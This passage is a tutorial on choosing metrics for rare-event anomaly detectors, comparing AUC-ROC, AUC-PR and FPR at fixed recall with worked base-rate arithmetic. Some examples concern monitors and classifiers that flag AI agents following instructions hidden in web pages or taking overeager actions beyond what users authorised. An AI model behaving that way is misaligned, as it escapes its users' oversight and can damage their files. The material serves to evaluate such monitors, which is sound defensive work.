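# Choosing metrics for rare-event anomaly detectors: AUC-ROC, AUC-PR, and false-positive rate at a fixed high recall

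## Scores, thresholds and base rates

An anomaly detector is a program that searches a stream of cases for the few that deserve attention, such as a fraudulent payment, an intrusion in a server's logs or a tumour on a screening image. Such detectors are now also used by operators of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (a mail client, a file system, a web browser). Most of what agents do is harmless, but operators want to catch the rare cases in which one deletes files it should have left alone or follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The cases a detector should catch are called anomalies, or positives, and all others are negatives.

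Researchers grade these detectors mainly by three metrics, all calculated from counts of true and false positives and negatives: the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), and the false-positive rate at a fixed high recall. The two areas summarize how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds, while the false-positive rate at a fixed recall describes its performance at one threshold.

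### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors give each case a numerical score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and a higher score means a more suspicious case. Almost any method can produce the score. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several designs on records of agents' tool calls. One is a logistic regression on how often the agent called each tool and ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. For another, the researchers show a second language model the user's request and the agent's actions, ask whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, have their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and average several ratings.

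A detector gives each case x a score f(x) and raises an alarm when f(x) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold. Choosing θ involves a trade-off, because a lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more negatives.

A threshold may give a different recall on new cases than on the cases used to set it. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs at the 20th percentile of attacked sessions' scores in the training data, so that it would catch 80% of those sessions. On the test data, the logistic regression caught 77% of attacked sessions, and a recurrent neural network that reads the sequence of calls caught 68%.

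### The four-cell table

Once the threshold is set, each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is anomalous and whether it raised an alarm. For example, an operator might run 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are anomalous, with a detector that catches 90% of the anomalies and raises an alarm on 1% of the normal sessions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
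| Negative | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct passes | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Four ratios from this table recur constantly:

- Prevalence (π) is the share of all cases that are anomalies, here 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%. Another name for it is the base rate.
- Recall (R) is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, here 90 / 100 = 90%. Other names are true-positive rate and, in medicine, sensitivity.
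- The false-positive rate, or FPR (F), is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, here 999 / 99,900 = 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99% here.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are anomalies, here 90 / 1,089 = 8.3%. Doctors call it the positive predictive value.

Recall is computed only from the table's row of anomalies and FPR only from its row of negatives, so doubling the number of negatives of the same kind changes neither. Precision is computed from a column, which includes both anomalies and negatives. When the number of negatives doubles, the false alarms double too but the hits stay at 90, so precision falls by nearly half.

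Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is useless for rare events. The detector above gets 90 + 98,901 cases right, an accuracy of 98.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm scores higher, at 99.9%, because it gets all 99,900 negatives right. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same failure at a prevalence of 1%, where a model that always predicts the common outcome is 99% accurate but detects no rare events.

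Accuracy equals πR + (1 − π)(1 − F), and a detector that never alarms has accuracy 1 − π. The difference is πR − (1 − π)F, which is positive only if hits outnumber false alarms. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that never alarms only when more than half of its alarms are true, and many useful detectors of rare events fall far short of that.

### What the base rate does to precision

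Precision follows from recall, FPR and prevalence. Out of N cases, πN are anomalies, and a share R of them raise an alarm, which gives πRN hits. The other (1 − π)N cases are negatives, and a share F of them raise an alarm, which gives (1 − π)FN false alarms. Dividing hits by all alarms, N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This identity is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For the running example, it gives a precision of 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 8.3%, as in the table. On a balanced test set, half anomalies and half negatives, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%.

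The identity is easier to remember in odds form. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that a random case is an anomaly, multiplied by R / F. In the example R / F is 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 90. On the balanced set, this turns even odds into 90 to 1. In the operator's traffic, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 90 to 999, or about eleven to one against.

Lowering the FPR can improve precision much more than raising recall can. If the detector caught every anomaly at the same FPR, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If its recall stayed at 90% and its FPR halved to 0.5%, precision would reach 15%. The FPR would have to drop to about 0.09% for half of all alarms to be true.

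In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation of a few tens of workstations that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The prevalence is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the detector needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same FPR and a more realistic recall of 70%, the share is 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is only about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson doubted that any detector of the time could keep its FPR near 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledged that the frequencies are assumptions rather than measurements, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to them. He also expected that a security officer who sees mostly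 false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even when there are few enough to investigate.

In the running example, 98,911 sessions raise no alarm, and 10 of them are anomalous, or roughly one in 9,900. This rate is low mostly because anomalies are rare. Even with no detector, only one session in 1,000 is anomalous.

Using the same R and F at a different prevalence assumes that the new anomalies resemble the old anomalies and the new negatives resemble the old negatives, so that only their proportions differ. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical testing, sensitivity and specificity are invariant to prevalence only if disease status is the sole variable affecting the test's outcome. Real populations often break this condition, in which case the identity still holds but the old R and F are the wrong values to use in it.

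### The running example as two curves

One threshold gives one pair of rates. To see what the detector does at other thresholds one needs the whole spread of its scores, and for the running example two normal curves of equal width will supply it. Negatives have scores centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Anomalies have scores with the same standard deviation, centred on 3.61. A threshold of 2.33 leaves 1% of the negatives above it and 90% of the anomalies, which reproduces the table. Sliding the threshold along gives other operating points, each with its own recall, FPR and precision:

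| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 99% | 10% | 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 3.09 | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 3.61 | 50% | 0.015% | 50 | 15 | 77% |

These rows all describe the same detector, with the same ability to tell anomalies from negatives. An operator who can read ten thousand alarms can catch 99 of the 100 anomalies, while one who can read only 65 alarms catches half of them. The table assumes normal curves for simplicity. Real negatives often include a group of harmless cases that closely resemble anomalies, and a high threshold would then let through more false alarms than the bottom rows show.

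### Comparing detectors and deciding whether to use one

Metrics for anomaly detectors serve two purposes. A research group uses them to compare candidate designs, often before anyone has settled where the winner will run, so it needs a metric that does not change with the proportion of anomalies in the test set. An operator uses them to judge whether one detector, at one threshold, will be usable on a particular stream of cases with particular people or software handling the alarms. This requires a metric that reflects how common anomalies are in the real stream, because that affects what fraction of the alarms will be real.

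Medicine has long used different metrics to evaluate a test and to interpret its results. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* recommends sensitivity and specificity for technology assessment and health policy, and predictive values for clinicians and patients who must act on a result. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for developers of bedside tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its precision, or positive predictive value, is 82% when half the patients have the condition and 19% when one in twenty does. The guide concludes that two tests can't be validly compared by their predictive values unless they were tried on populations with similar prevalence.

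Precision measured on a test set full of anomalies is therefore of little use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), detectors of failed agent runs reach a precision of 0.97 to 0.99. But 144 of the 165 runs are failures, so flagging every run would already give a precision of 0.87. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates, and advises operators to set the threshold by the number of alerts their team can handle.

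Such test sets are common in the field. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that no evaluation varied the share. Their own logistic regression has a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. On their test pool, where about half the sessions are attacks, its precision is about 80%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for each true alarm.

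Low prevalence can also make a seemingly negligible difference between detectors important. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high. The paper notes that this reverses the practical reading of its own test results. The identity implies that the ensemble catches about 6% more synthetic images than the single detector, and that on a balanced set the single detector's precision would be 99% and the ensemble's 94%, a gap that a reader might dismiss. The lower prevalence widens this gap but doesn't change which detector is more precise, because at any given prevalence precision depends only on R / F.

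One remedy is to measure R and F on whatever test set is available and then compute precision for a stated prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct, does this by reporting precision at a deployment base rate, alongside the share of anomalies missed. Pramod and colleagues instead avoid scores that depend on prevalence, because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They report recall with the FPR held below 10%, which is a sound basis for comparing their 17 monitor configurations. An operator with the running example's traffic could not simply adopt the same limit, since a detector at a 10% FPR would raise 9,990 false alarms, and even with perfect recall only one alarm in a hundred would be true.

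The lowest precision an operator can accept depends on what an alarm triggers. At 8.3%, a reviewer in the running example opens about twelve sessions for every anomaly found. If each takes five minutes, reviewing the 1,089 alarms takes about 90 hours. That may be too much for a small team, or it may be worthwhile, since finding 90 anomalies by opening sessions at random would mean reading about 90,000 sessions.

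Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector whose alarms go to software. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. A fast first stage wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions and lowers that rate to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real tool calls. The second stage also lowers recall. The full pipeline misses 17% of a set of 52 real "overeager" actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full pipeline could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If one checked action in a thousand were overeager, the full pipeline's measured rates would imply a precision of about 17%.

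Anthropic judges the result against the user's alternatives. Catching most of the dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who had been letting the agent run with no checks, but it may be worse for someone who had been reading every request carefully. False alarms are tolerable because a blocked agent is told the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so each one typically leads to a retry. If each had ended the session, the same 0.4% false-alarm rate would have been what Anthropic calls "a serious usability problem for long-running tasks".

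## What AUC-ROC measures and what it hides

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC-ROC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for one that scores cases at random.

### Drawing the curve

We draw the curve by sorting the cases by score and lowering the threshold past them one at a time. The table shows this for five anomalies and five negatives. Anomalies are far rarer in practice, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

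| Threshold | Case that now raises an alarm | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | anomaly | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | anomaly | 40% | 0% |
| 0.82 | negative | 40% | 20% |
| 0.74 | anomaly | 60% | 20% |
| 0.66 | negative | 60% | 40% |
| 0.51 | anomaly | 80% | 40% |
| 0.43 | negative | 80% | 60% |
| 0.35 | negative | 80% | 80% |
| 0.22 | anomaly | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | negative | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and nothing raises an alarm. As the threshold drops, each anomaly it passes moves the curve up by a fifth, and each negative moves it right by a fifth. The curve ends in the top right corner, where every case raises an alarm. If the five anomalies had the five highest scores, the curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

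### The area as a count of pairs

These steps divide the plot into 25 squares, with one row for each anomaly and one column for each negative, so each square represents one pair. A square lies under the curve if the curve rises through its row before crossing its column, which happens when the anomaly has the higher score. The two top anomalies outscore all five negatives, and the other three outscore four, three and one of them. So 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 18 squares lie under the curve, giving an area of 18/25, or 0.72. The area is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly outscores a randomly chosen negative.

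Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They also showed that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. A pair counts as 1 if the anomaly has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. In their example, one reader rated CT images of 109 patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and tied in 310, for a total of 2,642. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an area of 0.893. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

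Hanley and McNeil used the link to Wilcoxon's statistic to calculate the area's standard error. When anomalies are scarce, this standard error depends almost entirely on how many of them the test set contains. For an area of 0.90 measured on 20 anomalies, a common approximation to their formula gives a standard error of about 0.046, whether the set has 1,000 negatives or 10,000. Two detectors that score 0.90 and 0.93 on such a set could easily be equally good.

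We can also add up the area column by column. The height of the curve above each negative is the recall at that negative's score. In the example, these heights are 40%, 60%, 80%, 80% and 100%, which average 72%. AUC-ROC is thus the unweighted average of recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so recall at an FPR of 70%, where hardly anyone would run a detector, counts as much as recall at 0.1%.

### Why prevalence has no effect

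Suppose the test set contained ten copies of each negative. The curve would still move right by a fifth for each group of ten copies, so the area would still be 0.72. But precision at a threshold of 0.51 would fall from 4/6 to 4/24, because the two false alarms would become 20.

AUC-ROC doesn't depend on the share of anomalies in the data, which is useful when nobody knows the true rate. An operator of AI agents can't say in advance how many sessions attackers will hijack, and a research group building a test set has to choose what share of it will be attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited evaluations in which this share varied so widely that their precision figures can't be compared directly. The AUC-ROC figures may also differ, because one test set has subtler attacks or more confusing negatives, but the difference in shares doesn't itself change them.

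Comparing detectors at one threshold each is often inconclusive, because one may have higher recall and the other a lower FPR, and the costs of misses and false alarms are rarely known. The area under the ROC curve avoids choosing a threshold, which is one reason Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, preferred it to accuracy as a single-number summary of a learning algorithm. Bradley compared six algorithms on six medical data sets and found that the area was also better than accuracy at revealing statistically significant differences between the algorithms. But positives made up between a quarter and a half of the cases in every set, so the comparison did not test how useful the area is when anomalies are rare.

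### A high area with mostly false alarms

For two normal curves of equal width, AUC-ROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, d is 3.61, so AUC-ROC is 0.995, but at 90% recall eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

Both can be true because the operator has so many negatives. A random negative outscores a random anomaly in only 0.53% of pairs, but with 99,900 negatives, that means about 530 outscore an anomaly on average. The weakest anomalies raise this average, and only about 15 negatives outscore an anomaly in the middle of the range. In general, the average number of negatives ranked above an anomaly is (1 − AUC-ROC) times the number of negatives. On a test set with 100 negatives, the same AUC-ROC would mean an average of about half a negative above each anomaly, and the detector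 would look almost perfect.

The problem is hard to see on a plot of the ROC curve because the usable thresholds all lie at the extreme left. In the running example, at least half of the alarms are true only if the FPR is below about 0.065%. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, that range takes up less than a tenth of a millimetre, which is narrower than the printed curve. The example's threshold, at an FPR of 1%, is one millimetre from the left edge. Almost everything visible on the plot describes thresholds at which false alarms would overwhelm the operator.

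The area has the same limitation, because FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector that ranked 1% of negatives above every anomaly and the rest below every anomaly would have an AUC-ROC of 0.99. In the running example's traffic, it would raise 999 false alarms before detecting its first anomaly, and its precision would not exceed about 9% at any threshold.

### Axelsson's requirement for intrusion detectors

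Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are sick. The test still has an AUC-ROC of 0.99 when straight lines join its single operating point to the (0,0) and (1,1) corners of the ROC plot.

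The same arithmetic led Axelsson to require an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 at a recall of 70% for the imagined computer installation. He wanted at least half of all alarms to be true, and these rates would make 58% of them true. No one had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that even the target of one half was too lenient.

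Axelsson then compared this requirement with the results of three published evaluations, using the most favourable value wherever a source gave a range. He plotted the detectors' ROC curves but cut off the horizontal axis at an FPR of 5% in one plot and 0.01% in the other, because the relevant region would otherwise have been too small to see. All the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour rather than known attack patterns had FPRs at least ten times too high. Several systems had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high, which he estimated would give a precision between 15% and 0.15%. Three systems came close to the requirement, including the best in an evaluation run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He left open whether they would do as well in the field.

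The detector Axelsson asked for need not have a high AUC-ROC. He drew its curve as two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to a recall of 70% at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, and another from there to the top right corner. An operator can reach any point on either line by choosing at random, case by case, between the thresholds at its two ends. The area under these lines is only 0.85. The running example's detector has an area of 0.995 but catches just 26% of anomalies at that same FPR. In Axelsson's installation, about a third of its alarms would be true at that setting, compared with 58% for the detector he asked for.

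Axelsson concluded that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, "not in relation to the maximum number of possible false alarms". The horizontal axis of an ROC plot uses the second comparison, since FPR divides false alarms by the number of negatives. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returned to the argument and urged researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

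### Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated detectors of five levels of quality, from random to perfect, to compare ways of plotting performance. For each, they drew scores for 1,000 anomalies and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. They repeated this 1,000 times and plotted the median curves.

Two of the detectors performed between random and excellent, and both had an AUC-ROC of 0.8. The researchers labelled them by "early retrieval", meaning how well a detector does among its highest-scoring cases. The detector with poor early retrieval scores most anomalies near the top of the scale, but its scores for negatives are spread evenly over the whole scale, including the top. The detector with good early retrieval scores most negatives near the bottom, and its scores for anomalies are spread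 evenly.

At one threshold, the detector with poor early retrieval catches 500 anomalies at an FPR of 16%. That means 160 false alarms among 1,000 negatives and 1,600 among 10,000, so precision falls from about 76% to 24% while the ROC curve stays the same. This follows directly from the definitions, and no simulation was needed to establish it. The comparison between the two detectors is more revealing. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier chose imply these recalls:

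| FPR | Recall with poor early retrieval | Recall with good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 32% |
| 10% | 34% | 56% |
| 28% | 73% | 73% |
| 53% | 95% | 85% |

With 10,000 negatives, an FPR of 1% means 100 false alarms. At that setting, the first detector would catch about 39 anomalies (28% precision) and the second about 316 (76% precision). Above an FPR of 28%, the first detector catches more, so an operator who had to catch 95% of anomalies would do better with it, despite its "poor" label. AUC-ROC shows neither difference, because each detector's advantage in one part of the FPR range cancels its disadvantage in the other, leaving the areas equal.

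Saito and Rehmsmeier also tried the concentrated ROC plot, which stretches the left end of the FPR axis. With their setting, FPRs below 50% take up 97% of the axis, but those below 0.1% still take up less than 1%. The stretching made the difference in early retrieval easy to see. Like the ordinary ROC plot, the concentrated plot looked the same with 1,000 negatives as with 10,000, and the precision-recall plot was the only one they tried that changed.

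One review covered 58 genome-wide studies that trained support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Of the 33 with large, imbalanced data sets, 22 reported ROC curves or areas and only four reported precision-recall curves or areas.

They then re-analysed one of the 58, a study of MiRFinder, a program that searches genomes for microRNA genes (microRNAs are short RNA molecules that regulate other genes). They ran it and four other programs on two test sets. The first, from the original study, had 819 real genes and 11,060 decoys made by shuffling the letters of real sequences. The second had 111 real genes and 13,444 negatives, which were stretches of a worm's genome that another program had identified as likely functional RNA.

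| Program | AUC-ROC, first set | AUC-ROC, second set | AUC-PR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.015 |

On the second set, RNAmicro has the largest AUC-ROC, but MiRFinder has about twice its AUC-PR. MiRFinder does better at the left edge of the ROC plot, where it can find a quarter of the genes at 25% precision, which works out to an FPR of about 0.6%. RNAmicro does better over a wide range of higher FPRs, which would produce hundreds or thousands of false alarms for 111 genes.

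The paper says that the ROC plot for the second set hides how badly the programs perform, while the precision-recall plot shows it. This is partly right, since a reader who sees AUC-ROC values between 0.7 and 0.9 might well not guess how low the precision is. But AUC-ROC also fell by more than 0.2 between the two sets for four of the five programs, so it did reflect the greater difficulty of the second set. The second set has both rarer positives and more realistic negatives, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

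Saito and Rehmsmeier attribute the danger of ROC plots to "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". They say readers see a high specificity (a low FPR) and assume that most alarms are true. They didn't test this on readers, and their count of published studies shows only how often researchers use ROC curves. The explanation is still plausible because it matches the error in Axelsson's medical example, where people hear that a test is 99% accurate and expect a positive result to be nearly conclusive.

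### Whether the area is optimistic

AUC-ROC doesn't tend to overestimate what it measures when anomalies are rare, though critics often call it optimistic in that case. The running example's detector has an area of 0.995 both on a balanced test set and in the operator's traffic, so in both, a random anomaly outscores a random negative 99.5% of the time.

The area under the ROC curve isn't enough to predict how many alarms will be true, even when the prevalence is known. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two detectors have the same area and face the same mixture of cases, yet at an FPR of 1% their precision is 28% and 76%. Treating the area as such a prediction can also make a detector look worse than it is. Axelsson's required detector has an area of only 0.85, but it could find most intrusions with more true alarms than false ones.

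### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of zero up to a chosen cap. Medical statisticians introduced it in the late 1980s to leave out FPRs that no clinic would accept. Dividing it by the cap gives it a maximum of 1 and makes it the average recall over the remaining FPRs. This average equals the chance that a random anomaly outscores a negative drawn at random from the highest-scoring ones, which are the top 1% of negatives when the cap is 1%.

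In the running example, capping FPR at 1% gives an average recall of 82%, well below the full AUC-ROC of 0.995. The same cap separates Saito and Rehmsmeier's two detectors, giving an average recall of 2% for the one with poor early retrieval and 25% for the one with good early retrieval. Partial AUC still doesn't depend on prevalence, because it uses only recall and FPR.

Choosing an FPR cap means assuming how the detector will be used. An operator can often derive the cap from the number of alarms reviewers can handle. When anomalies are rare, nearly all sessions are negatives, so a team that can read 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 sessions needs an FPR of about 1% or less, whatever the exact prevalence. If the team instead requires half of its alarms to be true, the cap depends on the prevalence, and misestimating the prevalence makes the cap too strict or too loose.

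The choice of cap can change which detector scores higher. With a cap of 1%, the running example's detector has an average recall of 82%, compared with 70% for the detector Axelsson required. With a cap of 0.01%, the running example's detector averages 37% and Axelsson's about two thirds. A research group that doesn't know where its detector will run has no obvious reason to prefer either cap, and a group that picks the cap after seeing the curves can favour its own design. Partial AUC also weights all FPRs below the cap equally, as the full area does across its whole range, so with a cap of 1%, half of the weight falls on FPRs between 0.5% and 1%.

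A low cap also requires many negatives. A test set with 1,000 negatives has only ten in the top 1%, so one or two unusual cases can noticeably change the result. With a cap of 0.01%, the set would need 10,000 negatives for even one to fall within the range.

An evaluator who knows the required recall or the tolerable FPR can use a single point on the curve instead of a range. McNeil and Hanley (1984) described both options, recall at a fixed FPR and FPR at a fixed recall, and showed how to calculate confidence limits for them.

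## What AUC-PR measures and why it is preferred for rare anomalies

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a detector's precision against its recall at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 1. Precision compares false alarms with correct detections rather than with all negatives, so AUC-PR falls as anomalies become rarer, while AUC-ROC does not change.

### Drawing the curve and averaging precision

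The ten cases that traced the ROC curve also give a precision-recall curve. The threshold again moves down past one case at a time:

| Case that now raises an alarm | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anomaly | 1 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| anomaly | 2 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| negative | 2 | 1 | 40% | 67% |
| anomaly | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
| negative | 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| anomaly | 4 | 2 | 80% | 67% |
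| negative | 4 | 3 | 80% | 57% |
| negative | 4 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| anomaly | 5 | 4 | 100% | 56% |
| negative | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

As the detector's threshold is lowered, each negative it flags reduces precision without changing recall, while each anomaly it flags raises recall and, unless precision is already 100%, precision too. The curve therefore zigzags downwards from left to right, whereas a ROC curve never falls.

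Most researchers calculate the area as average precision, which is the mean of the precisions in the rows where an anomaly has just raised an alarm. For n anomalies with scores s₁ to sₙ,

average precision = (1/n) × Σ precision at threshold sᵢ

Here that is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667 + 0.556) / 5, or 0.79. Boyd, Eng and Page, in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (2013), interpret AUC-PR as the precision we should expect if we pick an anomaly at random and set the threshold at its score.

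With ten copies of each negative, the last three of those five precisions fall to 3/13, 4/24 and 5/45, and average precision drops from 0.79 to 0.50. AUC-ROC is 0.72 in both cases.

### Why straight lines between points are wrong

Some detectors give only a few distinct scores. A monitor that rates suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10 has at most ten useful thresholds. The points they produce may lie far apart on the plot, so an evaluator has to decide how to connect them. On a ROC plot, straight lines connect the points, as in the curve Axelsson drew.

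On a precision-recall plot a straight line is usually too high, as Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed. Choosing at random between two thresholds mixes their counts of hits and false alarms in a straight line. Precision is a ratio whose denominator, the number of alarms, changes along the way. In their example, one threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and the next gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. Each extra hit therefore costs five extra false alarms:

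| Hits | False alarms | Correct precision | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 37.5% | 45% |
| 7 | 15 | 32% | 40% |
| 8 | 20 | 29% | 35% |
| 9 | 25 | 26% | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 25% |

Drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve can greatly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich describe a test set of 433 anomalies and 56,164 negatives on which a detector ranks about 2% of the anomalies above every negative and does not separate the remaining cases. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while the correct area is 0.031. After the first nine or so anomalies, finding one more takes about 132 false alarms on average, so precision immediately drops to about 7%, while on the straight line it is still near 100%.

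Average precision credits each gain in recall with the precision at the lower of the two thresholds, instead of drawing a straight line between them. This is cautious when thresholds are far apart. Between the two thresholds in the table (on a test set with 20 anomalies), the correct area is 0.080, while the straight line gives 0.094 and average precision gives 0.063. The two methods give nearly the same area when almost every case has its own score. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compared them in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and got 0.354 for average precision and 0.353 for the straight-line area on continuous scores. With coarse scores, the straight-line area was too high.

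Boyd and colleagues tested eight ways of estimating the area on simulated scores, for which they knew the true value. They recommend three: average precision, a cautious version of the straight-line method, and Davis and Goadrich's interpolation through the median precision at each recall. Fitting two normal curves to the scores worked very well for normal scores but converged on the wrong answer for others. A method that keeps only the thresholds on the upper boundary of the ROC curve overestimated the area even with 10,000 cases, probably because it picks the thresholds that happened to do best on the test set. Researchers don't always name their method, so a small difference between two published values of AUC-PR may come from the software.

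### What a random detector scores

A detector that scores cases at random has a precision equal to the prevalence, π, at every threshold, because any random selection of cases contains about the same share of anomalies as the whole. Its AUC-PR is therefore about π, whereas its AUC-ROC is 0.5 for any test set. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, a random detector's AUC-PR would range from about 0.16 to 0.86, depending on the share of anomalies.

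An AUC-PR of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence of anomalies. It is 200 times the chance level if one case in a thousand is an anomaly, barely better than chance at a prevalence of 16%, and worse than chance at 25%. MiRFinder, the gene-finding program that Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested, had an AUC-PR of only 0.106 on their second test set, but this was about 13 times the chance level because real genes made up 0.8% of the set.

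On small test sets, the chance level is higher than the prevalence because an anomaly that lands near the top by luck adds a lot to the average. A random ordering of the ten cases above has an expected average precision of 0.61, compared with a prevalence of 0.50. For 10 anomalies among 1,000 cases, the figures are 0.016 and 0.010.

Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, calculates AUC-PR for detectors whose scores follow two normal curves by working out precision at each recall and averaging over all recalls. The same calculation for the running example gives:

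| Prevalence | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | AUC-PR of a random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% (the operator's traffic) | 0.995 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's installation) | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.00002 |

Dividing by the chance level reverses the effect of prevalence instead of removing it. The detector is the same in every row, but the ratio rises from 2 in the first row to 640 in the third.

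### False alarms in proportion to hits

The main argument for AUC-PR is that it falls sharply when false alarms outnumber hits, even if the false alarms are a tiny share of the negatives. Suppose a nightly backup job adds 100 harmless sessions to the operator's traffic, and the detector scores them all above every anomaly. A reviewer who starts with the highest score now has to open all 100 before reaching the first anomaly. AUC-PR falls from 0.64 to about 0.19, while AUC-ROC falls only from 0.995 to 0.994 because the new sessions are a thousandth of the negatives.

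AUC-PR also gives more weight to the top of the ranking. In the list of ten cases, the third is a negative and the fourth an anomaly, and swapping them raises average precision by 0.05. Swapping the eighth, also a negative, with the ninth, an anomaly, raises it by only 0.014. Either swap raises AUC-ROC by 0.04, since it corrects one pair out of 25. Analysts who work down a list of alerts until they run out of time see the effect of the first swap but may never reach the eighth and ninth cases.

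AUC-PR mostly reflects precision among the highest-ranked cases, which makes it less useful to anyone who must catch nearly every anomaly. In the running example, recalls above 90% contribute only about 0.004 of the AUC-PR of 0.64, so doubling precision throughout that range would barely change it. AUC-PR also averages precision over all recall levels, so the precision an operator gets at a particular threshold can be far from 0.64. In this example, precision is 94% at 30% recall and 8.3% at 90% recall.

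### When the two areas disagree

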